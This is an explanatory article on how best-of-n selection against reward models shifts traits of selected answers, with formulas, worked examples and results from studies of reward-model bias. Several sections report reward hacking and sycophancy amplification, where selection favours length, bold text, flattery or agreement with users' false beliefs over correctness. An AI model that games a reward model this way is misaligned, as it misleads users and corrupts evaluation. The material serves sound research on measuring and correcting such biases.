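# What best-of-n selection amplifies as the number of samples grows

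## How best-of-n selection works and how its effects are measured

Best-of-n selection, also called rejection sampling or reranking, is a way to get better answers from a language model without retraining it. A developer has the model write n answers to the same prompt, scores each one with a second model, called a reward model, and keeps the answer with the highest score. The reward model learns, imperfectly, from human judgements of which of two answers is better. An answer can score well because it is correct and clear, but also because it is long, has bold headings, sounds confident or agrees with the user. Raising n can favour all of these traits at once, so the answers selected at n = 256 may look quite unlike the model's usual answers.

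### Sampling several answers to one prompt

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the prompt and the text so far. The software around the model draws a token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write the probability of a whole text as the product of the probabilities of its tokens at each step.

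Two runs on the same prompt diverge as soon as the sampled tokens differ, and a different early word can change the answer's structure, length or conclusion. A setting called temperature controls the randomness. At temperature 1, the software samples from the model's unmodified probabilities. Lower temperatures concentrate the draws on the most likely tokens, and near zero all n answers would be almost identical, leaving little to choose between. The unchanged model that generates the answers is called the base policy, and the n answers to one prompt are called the candidate pool.

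### Training a reward model on comparisons

Developers usually build a reward model from a pretrained language model. They replace the output layer, which predicts the next token, with a layer that turns the model's internal representation of a prompt and an answer into a single number. They then train the model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a person has marked the better one. People find comparing two answers much easier than writing an ideal one.

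Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on several language models. A user asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another said it was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update and advised checking the latest sources. The user preferred the second answer, which was accurate. It was also longer and more cautious, and the label doesn't show why the user chose it.

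The standard way to turn such labels into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to one prompt, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

If two responses have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the reward model's weights to make the choices people made as probable as possible under this formula.

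The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding the same constant to every score for a prompt changes no prediction. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that this constant can vary freely from prompt to prompt. If an answer to one prompt scores 3.2 and an answer to another scores 1.1, the scores therefore don't show which answer is better. This doesn't affect best-of-n, which compares only answers to the same prompt. Pooling results across prompts requires converting the scores first. Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026), in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, replace each score with its position among the scores for the same prompt.

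### Picking the winner

Suppose the prompt asks how long to boil an egg, and n = 4. The four answers and their scores here are invented.

| Answer | Content | Words | Bold text | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Correct times for a soft and a firm yolk | 30 | No | 0.3 |
| B | The same times under bold headings, with storage tips | 130 | Yes | 1.4 |
| C | The same times, with a note on eggs straight from the fridge | 60 | No | 0.9 |
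| D | A wrong time | 20 | No | −0.8 |

Best-of-4 returns B, which scores 1.1 points higher than A. That lead corresponds to a predicted 75% chance that a person would prefer B to A. Selection avoided the wrong answer, and it also returned a response of 130 words, when a random draw would have averaged 60. If the pool had held only A, C and D, the user would have received C.

Developers use best-of-n most directly at answer time. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* describes its use in WebGPT, a question-answering model that could search the web. The best-of-64 version did better than the version trained by reinforcement learning, perhaps in part because 64 attempts let the model visit many more websites. Even best-of-4 significantly increased human preference for the model's answers. Developers also use best-of-n to choose training examples. *BrowserAgent* (2025) describes the general method,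 which is to sample several outputs, keep the top ones and fine-tune the model on them. Meta's Llama 2 is a well-known example. The next model is then trained on whatever the selection favours.

Best-of-n selection is also used to test reward models. In *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025), the base policy generated 16 answers per prompt at temperature 1, and each of 20 reward models selected the one it scored highest. The researchers then checked whether the reward models that ranked high on a benchmark also selected better answers. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, reports a correlation of 0.87 between its scores and average best-of-n performance on other tasks.

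Swapping the reward model while keeping the candidate pool fixed isolates the effect of the scoring, which can be large. Eisenstein and colleagues trained reward models that differed only in their random seeds and had almost the same accuracy on held-out comparisons. Two of them with different pretraining seeds gave the top score to different answers in best-of-16 selection more than half the time. Any finding about what best-of-n amplifies is therefore about a particular reward model and base policy.

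### Drift, and how to estimate it from one pool

A trait is any measurable property of an answer, such as its word count or whether it contains bold text. Drift is the change in a trait's average or frequency between one random sample (n = 1) and the best-of-n output, on the same prompts and with the same base policy. In the egg example, the average length rises from 60 words to 130, a drift of +70 words, and bold text goes from 25% of answers to 100%. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) tracks the same kind of difference for agreement with a user's false belief, and derives an exact expression for it from each answer's rank among the base policy's answers. The baseline has to be n = 1 because much of the drift may happen before n = 16, and a study that compares only n = 16 with n = 256 would miss it.

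The simplest way to measure drift at a given n is to run best-of-n many times and average the results, but a hundred repetitions at n = 256 take 25,600 answers to a single prompt and yield one point on the curve. An appendix to *WebGPT* (2021) describes a now-common method that needs fewer answers. It draws one pool of N answers, with N at least as large as the largest n of interest, and considers what best-of-n would return from every possible subset of n answers.

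Nobody has to list the subsets. Sort the pool by score so that rank 1 is the lowest and rank N the highest. The answer of rank i wins a subset exactly when the subset contains it and the other n − 1 members all come from the i − 1 answers below it. There are C(i−1, n−1) such subsets, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, out of C(N, n) in all. The answer of rank i therefore gets the weight

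w(i) = C(i−1, n−1) / C(N, n),

and the estimate is the weighted average of the trait over the pool. For the four egg answers the weights are as follows.

| Answer | Rank | Words | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 | n = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1 | 20 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 2 | 30 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 60 | 1/4 | 2/6 | 1/4 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 130 | 1/4 | 3/6 | 3/4 | 1 |
| Weighted average | | | 60 | 90 | 112.5 | 130 |

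Four answers are enough to estimate the whole curve from n = 1 to n = 4. The estimate is unbiased, so its average over many pools equals the true value. The trait can be anything measurable, because the reward score is used only to sort the answers. With large pools, the binomial coefficients become too big to compute directly. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) gives an equivalent form that cancels the common factors: w(i) = n/(N−n+1) multiplied by the product of (i−j)/(N−j+1) for j from 1 to n − 1.

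When answers have tied scores, an ordinary sort favours whichever comes later in the file, so *Holdout Best-of-N* (Shah and Li, 2026) averages the weights within each group of tied answers. Ties were common in the scores of Jacobson and colleagues, who stored them in a low-precision number format. In pools of 960 answers, only 6 to 40% of the values were distinct, depending on the configuration. The ties had a tiny effect on the winner's average rank, but they could have a larger effect on a trait if the tied answers differ in that trait.

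The method becomes less reliable as n approaches N because the estimate depends on fewer answers. The top-ranked answer gets weight n/N. With N = 8,192 and n = 16, that is 0.2%, and the estimate averages over hundreds of high-scoring answers. At n = 4,096, the top answer gets half the weight, the next about a quarter and the one after that about an eighth. At n = N, there is only one subset, so the result for that prompt depends on a single answer. If that answer is unusually short, the estimated drift for the prompt drops too.

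In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) sampled 8,192 answers to each of 128 prompts, over a million in total, and ran their curves to n = 8,192. At that n, each prompt yields only one selected answer, so the last point is based on 128 answers. A smooth curve doesn't show that the estimates are accurate, because neighbouring points reuse the same answers and tend to err in the same direction. Using more prompts would reduce this error. Shah and Li advise computing error bars from the variation between prompts and warn against treating the candidates within a pool as independent repetitions.

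### KL divergence as a scale for n

The count n is an awkward scale for selection pressure, because going from 1 candidate to 16 changes the output far more than going from 1,001 to 1,016. Researchers often use the KL divergence between the best-of-n output and the base policy instead. Take an answer that best-of-n returns, compute how many times likelier best-of-n is to return it than the base policy is to write it, and take the logarithm of that ratio. The average over returned answers is the KL divergence, in nats if the logarithm is natural. For best-of-n the usual formula is

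KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

An answer's reward quantile is the share of the base policy's answers to the same prompt that score no higher than it does. Best-of-n is n·u^(n−1) times as likely as a single draw to return an answer at quantile u, since any of the n draws could be that answer and the other n − 1 must all score below it. The logarithm of this ratio is log n + (n − 1)·log u. The average of log u for the best of n draws is −1/n, so the average log ratio, which is the KL divergence of best-of-n from the base policy, is log n − (n − 1)/n.

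The formula gives 1.84 nats for n = 16, 3.17 for n = 64, 4.55 for n = 256 and 7.32 for n = 4,096. Once n is large, each doubling of n adds about 0.69 nats. OpenAI estimates that reaching 10 nats would take around 60,000 samples.

Several papers had treated the formula as always exact, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) showed in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. It is exact when draws never tie, which also requires that the same answer never turns up twice. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. The true divergence stays below log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is close for answers several paragraphs long, because repeats are so unlikely, but it can be far too high for one-word answers.

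KL divergence also doesn't show which traits have changed. A scorer that gave every distinct text a fixed random number would produce the same 1.84 nats at n = 16 as a good reward model, with no systematic drift in length or any other trait. The scale is useful for comparing studies, and it shows how little of the range the trait measurements cover. Eisenstein and colleagues stopped at n = 32 for dialogue and n = 64 for summaries. *BiasReducer* (2026), which tests corrections to reward models, goes up to n = 256, or about 4.5 nats. Most published trait measurements end there or earlier, although experiments that track only reward have taken n well into the thousands.

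### Rising scores and judged quality

The average winning score cannot fall as n grows, because adding a candidate never lowers the maximum. A rising score is therefore weak evidence that the answers are getting better. If the scorer is noisy, giving the same answer different scores on different calls, the winning score can rise even when all candidates are equally good. Shah and Li address this by evaluating the winner with scores that were not used to select it.

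Independent ratings of quality often rise less with n than the reward model's scores do. In *BiasReducer*, a judge used a scale from 1 to 10 to rate the answers that an uncorrected reward model selected. The average ratings at n = 16, 64 and 256 were 4.84, 4.82 and 4.96 for one base policy and 4.16, 4.54 and 4.43 for the other. Quality can also fall, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a larger reward model in place of human judges. Such a decline depends on whether the reward model's errors go together with particular kinds of answer. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simple case of a reward model that is wrong by the same constant everywhere, which ranks answers exactly as the true reward does, so selecting on it does no harm at any n.

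A second reward model can provide an independent measure of the effects of selection, within limits. The WebGPT researchers trained one on a separate part of their data, and its scores predicted human preference well up to n = 64. They expected it to overestimate human preference at larger n, because selection would eventually over-optimise the second model as well.

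## Why a trait becomes more or less common as n grows

Whether best-of-n makes answers longer, bolder or more agreeable depends on which traits are common among the highest-scoring answers. Shapira and colleagues express this as an exact formula that works for any trait. Its only inputs are the base policy's answers and the reward model's ranking of them.

### From the weight of one answer to the drift of a trait

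For a fixed prompt, let g be the value of a trait in an answer. For length, g is the word count. For a yes/no trait such as bold text, g is 1 if the answer has it and 0 if not. Let U be the answer's reward quantile, so an answer with U = 0.9 scores at least as high as 90% of the base policy's answers to that prompt. We assume for now that scores never tie.

If an answer is at quantile U, best-of-n returns it n·U^(n−1) times as often as a single draw would. The KL formula is derived from this weight.

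To find the trait's average in the best-of-n output, take its average over ordinary answers, but count each answer with that weight:

average after best-of-n = E[g · n·U^(n−1)],

where E stands for the average over the base policy's answers. The weights themselves must average 1, because best-of-n always returns exactly one answer. It follows that E[U^(n−1)] = 1/n.

The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. It is positive when they tend to be high together. Here,

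Cov(g, U^(n−1)) = E[g·U^(n−1)] − E[g]/n.

Multiplying by n turns the right-hand side into the average after best-of-n minus the average before it, which is the drift:

drift = n·Cov(g, U^(n−1)).

A trait grows if it goes together with a high value of U^(n−1), and shrinks if it goes together with a low one. Raising U to the power n − 1 makes the weights increasingly lopsided as n grows:

| Reward quantile of the answer | Weight at n = 4 | n = 16 | n = 64 | n = 256 |
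|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.0005 | about 0 | about 0 |
| 0.90 | 2.9 | 3.3 | 0.08 | about 0 |
| 0.95 | 3.4 | 7.4 | 2.5 | 0.0005 |
| 0.99 | 3.9 | 13.8 | 34 | 19.7 |
| 0.999 | 4.0 | 15.8 | 60 | 198 |

An answer at the 95th percentile is about seven times as common after best-of-16 as in a single draw, but best-of-256 almost never returns it. The break-even point, where selection leaves an answer as common as it was in a single draw, rises from the 83rd percentile at n = 16 to about the 98th at n = 256. So whether a trait becomes more or less common depends on mostly different answers at n = 16 than at n = 256.

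The formula needs a correction when scores tie or when the same answer can turn up twice. If a model has two equally likely outputs, the better one has U = 1, so at n = 16 the formula gives it a weight of 16 and a probability of 800%. *BOND* (2024), which presents a method for training a model to imitate best-of-n, derives the exact weight, which replaces the factor n with the sum 1 + q + q² + … + q^(n−1). Here q is the share of answers that score strictly lower divided by the share that score no higher. For the better of the two outputs, q is one half, so the sum is almost 2 and the probability is just below 100%. For answers of several paragraphs with few ties, q is so close to 1 that the sum is almost n.

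### A trait can spread without earning any reward

The covariance depends only on where answers with the trait rank, whatever the reason they rank there. Suppose half of the base policy's answers are right, and a reward model ranks every right answer above every wrong one, with nothing else affecting the score. Suppose 40% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones contain a worked example. A single draw then contains a worked example 25% of the time. Best-of-4 returns a right answer 15 times out of 16, so its answer contains a worked example 38% of the time. Selection makes worked examples more common even though deleting one from an answer wouldn't change that answer's score.

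A reward model may give a small bonus for bold text while the base policy uses bold text mostly in answers that are poor for other reasons. Bold text could then become rarer as n grows, despite the bonus. A change in how common a trait is therefore doesn't show, on its own, whether the reward model rewards that trait. Testing this requires comparing answers that differ only in the trait.

The size of a bonus also matters only through its effect on the ranking. Sriraman and Block (2026) point out in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that multiplying every reward by a positive constant leaves best-of-n unchanged. Any other transformation that preserves the order also leaves it unchanged. A bonus of 0.1 points for bold text changes few winners if candidates for the same prompt usually differ by several points, but it could change many if their scores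 are nearly equal.

### A yes/no trait that levels off

Suppose a trait appears in 10% of the base policy's answers to a prompt. It appears in 30% of the top tenth by reward and 7.78% of the rest, and its rate is constant within each group. The best of n draws falls below a given quantile only if all n draws do, a fact Beirami and colleagues use to derive the exact best-of-n distribution. The probability that the winner lies between quantiles a and b is therefore b^n − a^n, which lets us calculate the trait's rate at any n.

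At n = 4, the winner comes from the bottom nine tenths with probability 0.9^4, or 66%, and from the top tenth with probability 34%. The trait's rate is then 0.66 × 7.78% + 0.34 × 30%, or about 15%. At n = 16, 81% of winners come from the top tenth, and the rate is 26%. By n = 64, nearly all of them do, and the rate levels off at 30%, the trait's share of the top tenth. Raising n further only selects higher-ranked samples within the top tenth, where the trait is equally common throughout.

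A plateau in measured data may not continue at larger n. If a trait's rate stays at 30% from n = 32 to n = 64, the trait is probably about equally common throughout the top few percent of samples by score. But the top 0.1% supplies only 6% of the winners at n = 64, so the trait's rate there could be quite different without much effect on the measured rate.

### Reversal at large n

Suppose only the composition of the top tenth changes, so that 5% of the top hundredth and 32.8% of the next nine hundredths have the trait. The trait still appears in 30% of the top tenth and 10% of the base policy's outputs.

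| n | Winner from the top 1% | From the next 9% | From the bottom 90% | Trait rate, top tenth even at 30% | Trait rate, top hundredth at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 9% | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| 4 | 4% | 30% | 66% | 15% | 15% |
| 16 | 15% | 67% | 19% | 26% | 24% |
| 64 | 47% | 52% | 0.1% | 30% | 20% |
| 256 | 92% | 8% | about 0 | 30% | 7% |

If the trait's rate in the top hundredth is 5%, its rate under best-of-n peaks at about 25% near n = 24, is back below its starting value of 10% by n = 171, and eventually settles at 5%. The base policy and the reward model stay the same as n changes. An experimenter who stopped at n = 16 would report that best-of-n more than doubles the trait's rate, while one who compared only n = 1 with n = 256 would report that best-of-n slightly reduces it.

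The reward tilt, which is the average reward of answers with the trait minus that of answers without it, is nearly the same in both cases. If the scores follow a normal curve, the tilt is 0.43 standard deviations when the trait is equally common throughout the top tenth of answers, and 0.41 when its rate in the top hundredth is 5%. Both values correctly predict that the trait becomes more common at small n. At n = 256, though, its rate is 30% in the first case and 7% in the second. The two cases differ sharply only in the top 1% of answers, which hardly affect an average over all answers but supply 92% of the winners at that n.

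To see why averages work better at small n, write the drift for a yes/no trait with base rate p:

drift = n·p(1 − p) × (average U^(n−1) with the trait − average U^(n−1) without it).

At n = 2 the bracket is the difference in average reward quantile, and every answer contributes to it. It also equals W − 1/2, where W is the probability that a random answer with the trait outscores a random answer without it. In both examples W is 61%, and best-of-2 raises the trait's rate from 10% to 12%. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, derive the same condition for correctness, showing that accuracy rises from n = 1 to n = 2 exactly when a correct answer outscores an incorrect one more than half the time.

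The reward tilt and W aren't quite the same. Shapira and colleagues prove that a positive tilt guarantees that a trait becomes more common under weak pressure, but only for the weighting used in reinforcement learning, which depends on the size of the rewards. In best-of-n, a few extreme scores can make the tilt misleading even at n = 2. Suppose half of all answers have a trait. Of those, nine in ten score one point below every answer without it, and the rest score 20 points above. The tilt is +1.1 points, but an answer with the trait beats one without it only 10% of the time (W = 10%). The trait's rate falls from 50% to 30% at n = 2, then climbs to 56% at n = 16 and 96% at n = 64.

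For large n, a better check than the tilt is to compare how common the trait is in the top tenth, the top hundredth and so on, as far up as the sample allows.

### Curves that turn more than once

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, list four ways true quality can change as n grows: it can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall steadily. Yano and colleagues arrive at the same four patterns for accuracy. In their account, W determines whether accuracy rises or falls at first, and its eventual direction depends on whether correct or incorrect answers dominate the extreme top of the ranking.

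Khalaf and colleagues also state a theorem that the curve has at most one turning point, for any bounded measure of true quality. But the curve has two if the trait in the last example appears in 40% of the top thousandth and 1.1% of the next nine thousandths, which keeps the top hundredth at 5% overall. The rate then rises to 24% at n = 16, falls to 12% at n = 256 and climbs again to 26% at n = 1,000. The theorem therefore fails when a trait alternates between common and rare on the way up the ranking, so a curve that has peaked and started to fall may rise again at larger n.

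### Correct answers as a test case

Yano and colleagues looked for reversals in real reward scores. They used six reward models to score the answers in an existing dataset, which has 10,000 answers to each problem and covers 2,878 pairings of a maths or coding problem with a language model. Correct answers usually had the higher average score, but the scores of incorrect answers often varied more. Both were true in 71% of cases.

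If both groups' scores follow normal curves, this combination produces a rise followed by a fall. The higher average helps correct answers at small n, but the highest score among n draws grows faster in the group with the larger spread. Yano and colleagues estimate that the incorrect answers catch up at around

n* = exp( (difference in averages)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²) ).

n* only roughly estimates where the peak falls, and it is very sensitive to the lead in the average. With standard deviations of 1 and 1.5, n* is about 7 for a one-point lead and about 3,000 for a two-point lead.

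The measured accuracies reversed less often than one might expect from the 71%. Overall accuracy kept rising up to n = 8,192 with all four reward models whose accuracy the appendix reports. With the smallest, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B, it rose from 32.6% at n = 32 to 37.3%. Accuracy with the same model fell from 15.8% to 3.7% on the subset of problems that the researchers classed as reward hacking. This is evidence that reversals happen, but the size of the fall is hard to interpret because the researchers picked those problems for showing one.

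Some reversals may not have appeared because they lie beyond n = 8,192. Another likely reason is that part of the extra spread is among low scores. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the scores of incorrect answers had a longer tail at the bottom than at the top with all six reward models. Very low scores increase the standard deviation but are never selected, so the standard deviation is a poor substitute for examining the highest scores directly.

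### A trait measured on a scale

For a trait such as length, the covariance formula becomes very simple if the trait and the reward are jointly normal, meaning that each follows a bell curve and the average of one rises in a straight line with the other. Let z be the reward, rescaled for each prompt to have average 0 and standard deviation 1. An answer's length can then be split into two parts:

length = average length + correlation × spread × z + noise,

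where the spread is the standard deviation of length, and the noise is unrelated to the reward. Best-of-n picks the answer with the highest z. The noise plays no part in the choice, so it still averages zero among the winners. This leaves

drift = correlation × spread × expected maximum of n normal draws.

*Order statistics for normal distributions* (Cook, 2022) gives the last factor as an integral, which for the maximum is n∫x·Φ(x)^(n−1)·φ(x)dx. φ is the normal density, and Φ(x) is the share of draws below x, which is the reward quantile U. The integral therefore averages the reward using the same weight, n·U^(n−1).

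With a correlation of 0.3 and a spread of 60 words, the results are as follows.

| n | Expected maximum | Extra words |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.77 | 32 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 42 |
| 256 | 2.83 | 51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 58 |

More than half of the drift at n = 1,000 has already occurred by n = 16. The growth slows but never stops, because the expected maximum increases roughly like √(2 log n). That approximation is about a third too high at n = 16 and 15% too high at n = 1,000, so the integral is better for predictions.

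A correlation of 0.3 is modest, since the reward accounts for only 9% of the variation in length. At n = 16, about three in ten winners would still be shorter than the base policy's average answer. A reader comparing a handful of outputs could easily miss a 32-word increase in average length, but averaging over a few hundred prompts would make it clear.

The raw scores don't have to be normally distributed. Only their order matters, so a researcher can replace each score with the normal value at the same quantile before measuring the correlation. Using raw scores is riskier because they may not be normal. In one of Yano and colleagues' comparisons, which used a reward model called RAMO, 47% of the score distributions for correct answers and about 5% of those for incorrect answers passed a standard test of normality.

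The assumption that average length rises in a straight line with reward is more likely to fail. A reward model may score longer answers higher only up to a point, after which extra length makes no difference or rambling lowers the score. If average length stopped rising above the 90th percentile of reward, the drift in this example would level off at about 24 words, and the predicted 51 words at n = 256 would be more than twice the true value. The correlation over the whole pool is a poor way to detect this levelling off, because most of the answers score below the 90th percentile. Length limits have a similar effect, because selection cannot return an answer longer than the generation software allows.

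The correlation must also be measured among answers to the same prompt. Across prompts, length and reward may be correlated only because some questions need long answers and those answers happen to get high scores. Best-of-n never compares answers to different questions, so such a correlation doesn't affect which answer it selects. Calculating the drift for each prompt and then averaging avoids this error.

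### Limits set by the candidate pool

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* notes that best-of-n only returns answers that the base policy wrote. If a trait has base rate p, a pool of n answers contains at least one with the trait with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n, and the trait's rate after selection can't exceed that. If a trait appears once in 10,000 answers and the reward model always ranks it first, its rate after selection is 2.5% at n = 256 and reaches 50% at n of about 6,900. A language model that samples from its full distribution gives some probability to every possible text, so almost no answer is strictly impossible, but many kinds of answer are too unlikely to appear at any practical n.

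The pool also limits how far selection can suppress a trait. If 99% of answers have the trait, then in 85% of pools of 16, every answer has it. Even a reward model that always scores answers without the trait higher can't reduce its rate below 85% at n = 16.

A trait that every candidate shares can't become more or less common, since the covariance of anything with a constant is zero. For the weighting used in reinforcement learning, Shapira and colleagues show that the change in a yes/no trait contains the factor p(1 − p), which also appears in the best-of-n formula above. This factor is largest when half of the answers have the trait and close to zero when nearly all or nearly none do. They conclude that a base policy confident enough to answer the same way whatever the user believes leaves almost no room for amplification. For best-of-n, this conclusion holds only while n is small compared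 with 1/p. A trait found in 1% of answers has a p(1 − p) of 0.0099, but if those answers always score highest, its rate is 15% at n = 16 and 92% at n = 256.

Best-of-n selection can make a trait more or less common only if candidates for the same prompt differ in that trait. Suppose the base policy always answers one prompt in ten with a table and never uses tables for the others. The candidates for any given prompt then either all contain tables or all lack them, so the share of answers with tables stays at 10% for every n, however highly the reward model scores tables.

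## What reward models overvalue when quality is equal

Bold text can become more common under best-of-n simply because good answers often contain it. To test whether a reward model rewards the bold itself, a researcher can run a matched-pair test, which means copying each answer, removing the bold and scoring both versions. If bold has no systematic effect on the score, the bold version should win about half of the pairs, counting a tie as half a win.

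### Six patterns and seven preference models

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) ran this test on seven models that judge answers. They had seven open language models answer prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. For each of six patterns, they picked 200 answers that contained it and made a copy of each without it. The "affirmative" pattern is an opening such as "Sure". The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the version with the pattern won.

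| Model | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation mark | Link | Affirmative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5 | 75.75 | 86.75 | 80.5 | 87.25 | 88.75 |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.25 | 88.75 | 97.25 | 77.75 | 75 | 85 |
| Pairwise-model | 97 | 93.5 | 70.5 | 64.25 | 84.75 | 47.75 |
| ArmoRM | 98 | 50.5 | 55 | 34.5 | 27 | 28.5 |
| FsfairX | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15 | 28.5 | 64.5 | 59.5 |
| OffsetBias | 77.5 | 84 | 28 | 38 | 62 | 30.5 |
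| Zephyr | 37.5 | 50 | 26.5 | 72 | 58 | 21 |

With 200 pairs, chance alone can move a win rate by about 7 points either way, so ArmoRM's results for lists and emoji are consistent with no preference, but its 98% for bold text is not. Six of the seven models favoured bold, while the win rates for emoji ranged from 15% to 97%. The first three models in the table compare two answers directly. ArmoRM, FsfairX and OffsetBias score each answer separately, as the reward models in best-of-n usually do, and none of them clearly favoured emoji.

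OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX trained further on data meant to remove several biases. Its win rate for bold text is lower than FsfairX's, but its win rate for lists is higher.

A win rate measures how consistently a trait raises the score, but it is a poor measure of how much. If a reward model always added 0.1 points for bold text, the bold response would win every matched pair, but the bonus would change few best-of-n winners when scores differ widely.

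Formatting can outweigh differences in content, though. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, two answers correctly calculate the length of a building's shadow, and GPT-4 ranked the slightly more rigorous one first. When the researchers added bold text to the other answer, GPT-4 ranked that one first.

### From preference data to scores

Reward models learn from comparisons in which the better answer is often also the longer one. In the Chatbot Arena votes that Zhang and colleagues analysed, the preferred answers averaged 192 words and the others 160. In AlpacaEval, a benchmark judged by GPT-4, the averages were 325 and 239. People also tended to choose answers with bold text, lists, exclamation marks and an affirmative tone. GPT-4 usually favoured these more strongly, and also favoured emoji and links.

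These averages don't separate one trait from another. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tried to separate them with a regression on 15,000 comparisons from a dataset of human preferences about helpfulness. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's stated views. The regression then predicted the human choice with the Bradley-Terry formula, using the sum Σ αᵢφᵢ in place of the difference in scores. The value φᵢ is +1 if answer A has more of feature i, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they are level, and the regression estimates the weight αᵢ. The regression predicted 71.3% of held-out choices correctly, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

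Whether an answer matched the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently one of the strongest predictors of whether people chose it. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to win. No single feature changed the probability by more than about 6 percentage points, for example from 50% to 56%. The estimates depend on GPT-4's labels, so if GPT-4 sometimes labeled persuasive falsehoods as true, the estimated effect of truthfulness would be wrong.

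A reward model can prefer responses with a trait in nearly 100% of matched pairs even if humans prefer them only 56% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 56% preference corresponds to a reward difference of 0.24. A reward model that learned exactly that bonus and applied it every time would pick the version with the trait in every matched pair.

Reward models can also favor a trait more than people do. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) edited answers to add length, list structure, jargon, flattery or agreement, or vagueness, then had both people and reward models choose between the versions. Across the five traits, having more of the trait correlated on average +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's. Human votes are noisier than a reward model's scores, which would weaken the human correlation but wouldn't by itself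 reverse its sign.

In their injection experiment, Zhang and colleagues showed that a reward model can learn a preference from very little data. They removed every example containing the pattern under study from a set of UltraFeedback comparisons, which GPT-4 had labelled. They then added a small number of pairs in which the preferred answer had a list and the other was the same answer without it, and trained a reward model on the mixture.

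| Share of injected data | Win rate for lists | Win rate for bold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61% |
| 0.35% | 74% | 66% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88% |
| 1.40% | 79.5% | – |

The 0.7% is at most about 500 pairs. The list preference appeared almost at once and then grew slowly, while most of the bold preference appeared between 0.35% and 0.7%. So few pairs are enough partly because the two answers in an injected pair differ only in the use of a list, so training can fit the label only by raising the score for lists. The cleaned dataset also had no lists left to counteract the new pairs. A few hundred mislabelled examples would probably have a smaller effect in an ordinary dataset, where lists appear in both good and bad answers.

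A pattern in the training data doesn't always become a preference in the model. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) tested this with two text classifiers trained on the same data. They found ten surface patterns that predicted the labels, then edited each one out to see whether the classifiers' predictions changed. One classifier relied on nine of the patterns and the other on six.

### Tests of newer reward models

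A more demanding test gives the worse answer more of the trait. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduced JudgeBiasBench, which starts from pairs of answers in which people have marked the better one. For traits such as length or formatting, a language model weakens the trait in the better answer and adds it to the worse one. The researchers discarded edited pairs if a stronger model no longer preferred the answer people had chosen. They then measured how many of a reward model's correct rankings became wrong after the edits. Starting from correct rankings helps to distinguish a bias from a failure to recognise the better answer.

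| Reward model | Accuracy before edits | Length | Formatting | Assertive wording | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B | 80.3% | 12.5% | 22.2% | 7.0% | 10.5% |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 83.0% | 15.5% | 20.4% | 6.3% | 13.7% |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 79.8% | 22.2% | 46.8% | 21.6% | 13.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Base-RM | 79.3% | 31.8% | 38.4% | 20.6% | 18.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM | 83.1% | 38.2% | 35.2% | 20.7% | 19.8% |
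| Tulu-3-8B-RL-RM | 80.3% | 30.8% | 40.4% | 18.6% | 20.5% |
| GRM-Llama3-8B | 79.8% | 21.4% | 50.2% | 28.1% | 16.6% |

The four columns on the right show the share of correct rankings that each kind of edit reversed. Formatting edits reversed the most rankings for six of the seven models. Ordinary accuracy predicts these results poorly. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM and Skywork-V2-Llama-3.1-8B are almost equally accurate, but length edits reversed more than twice as many correct rankings in the first.

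Some rankings would change after any rewording, so these percentages overstate the bias. Across all the edits to Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B's pairs, 270 correct rankings became wrong and 200 wrong ones became correct, a net loss of 70 out of 3,004 rankings, or 2.3 percentage points of accuracy.

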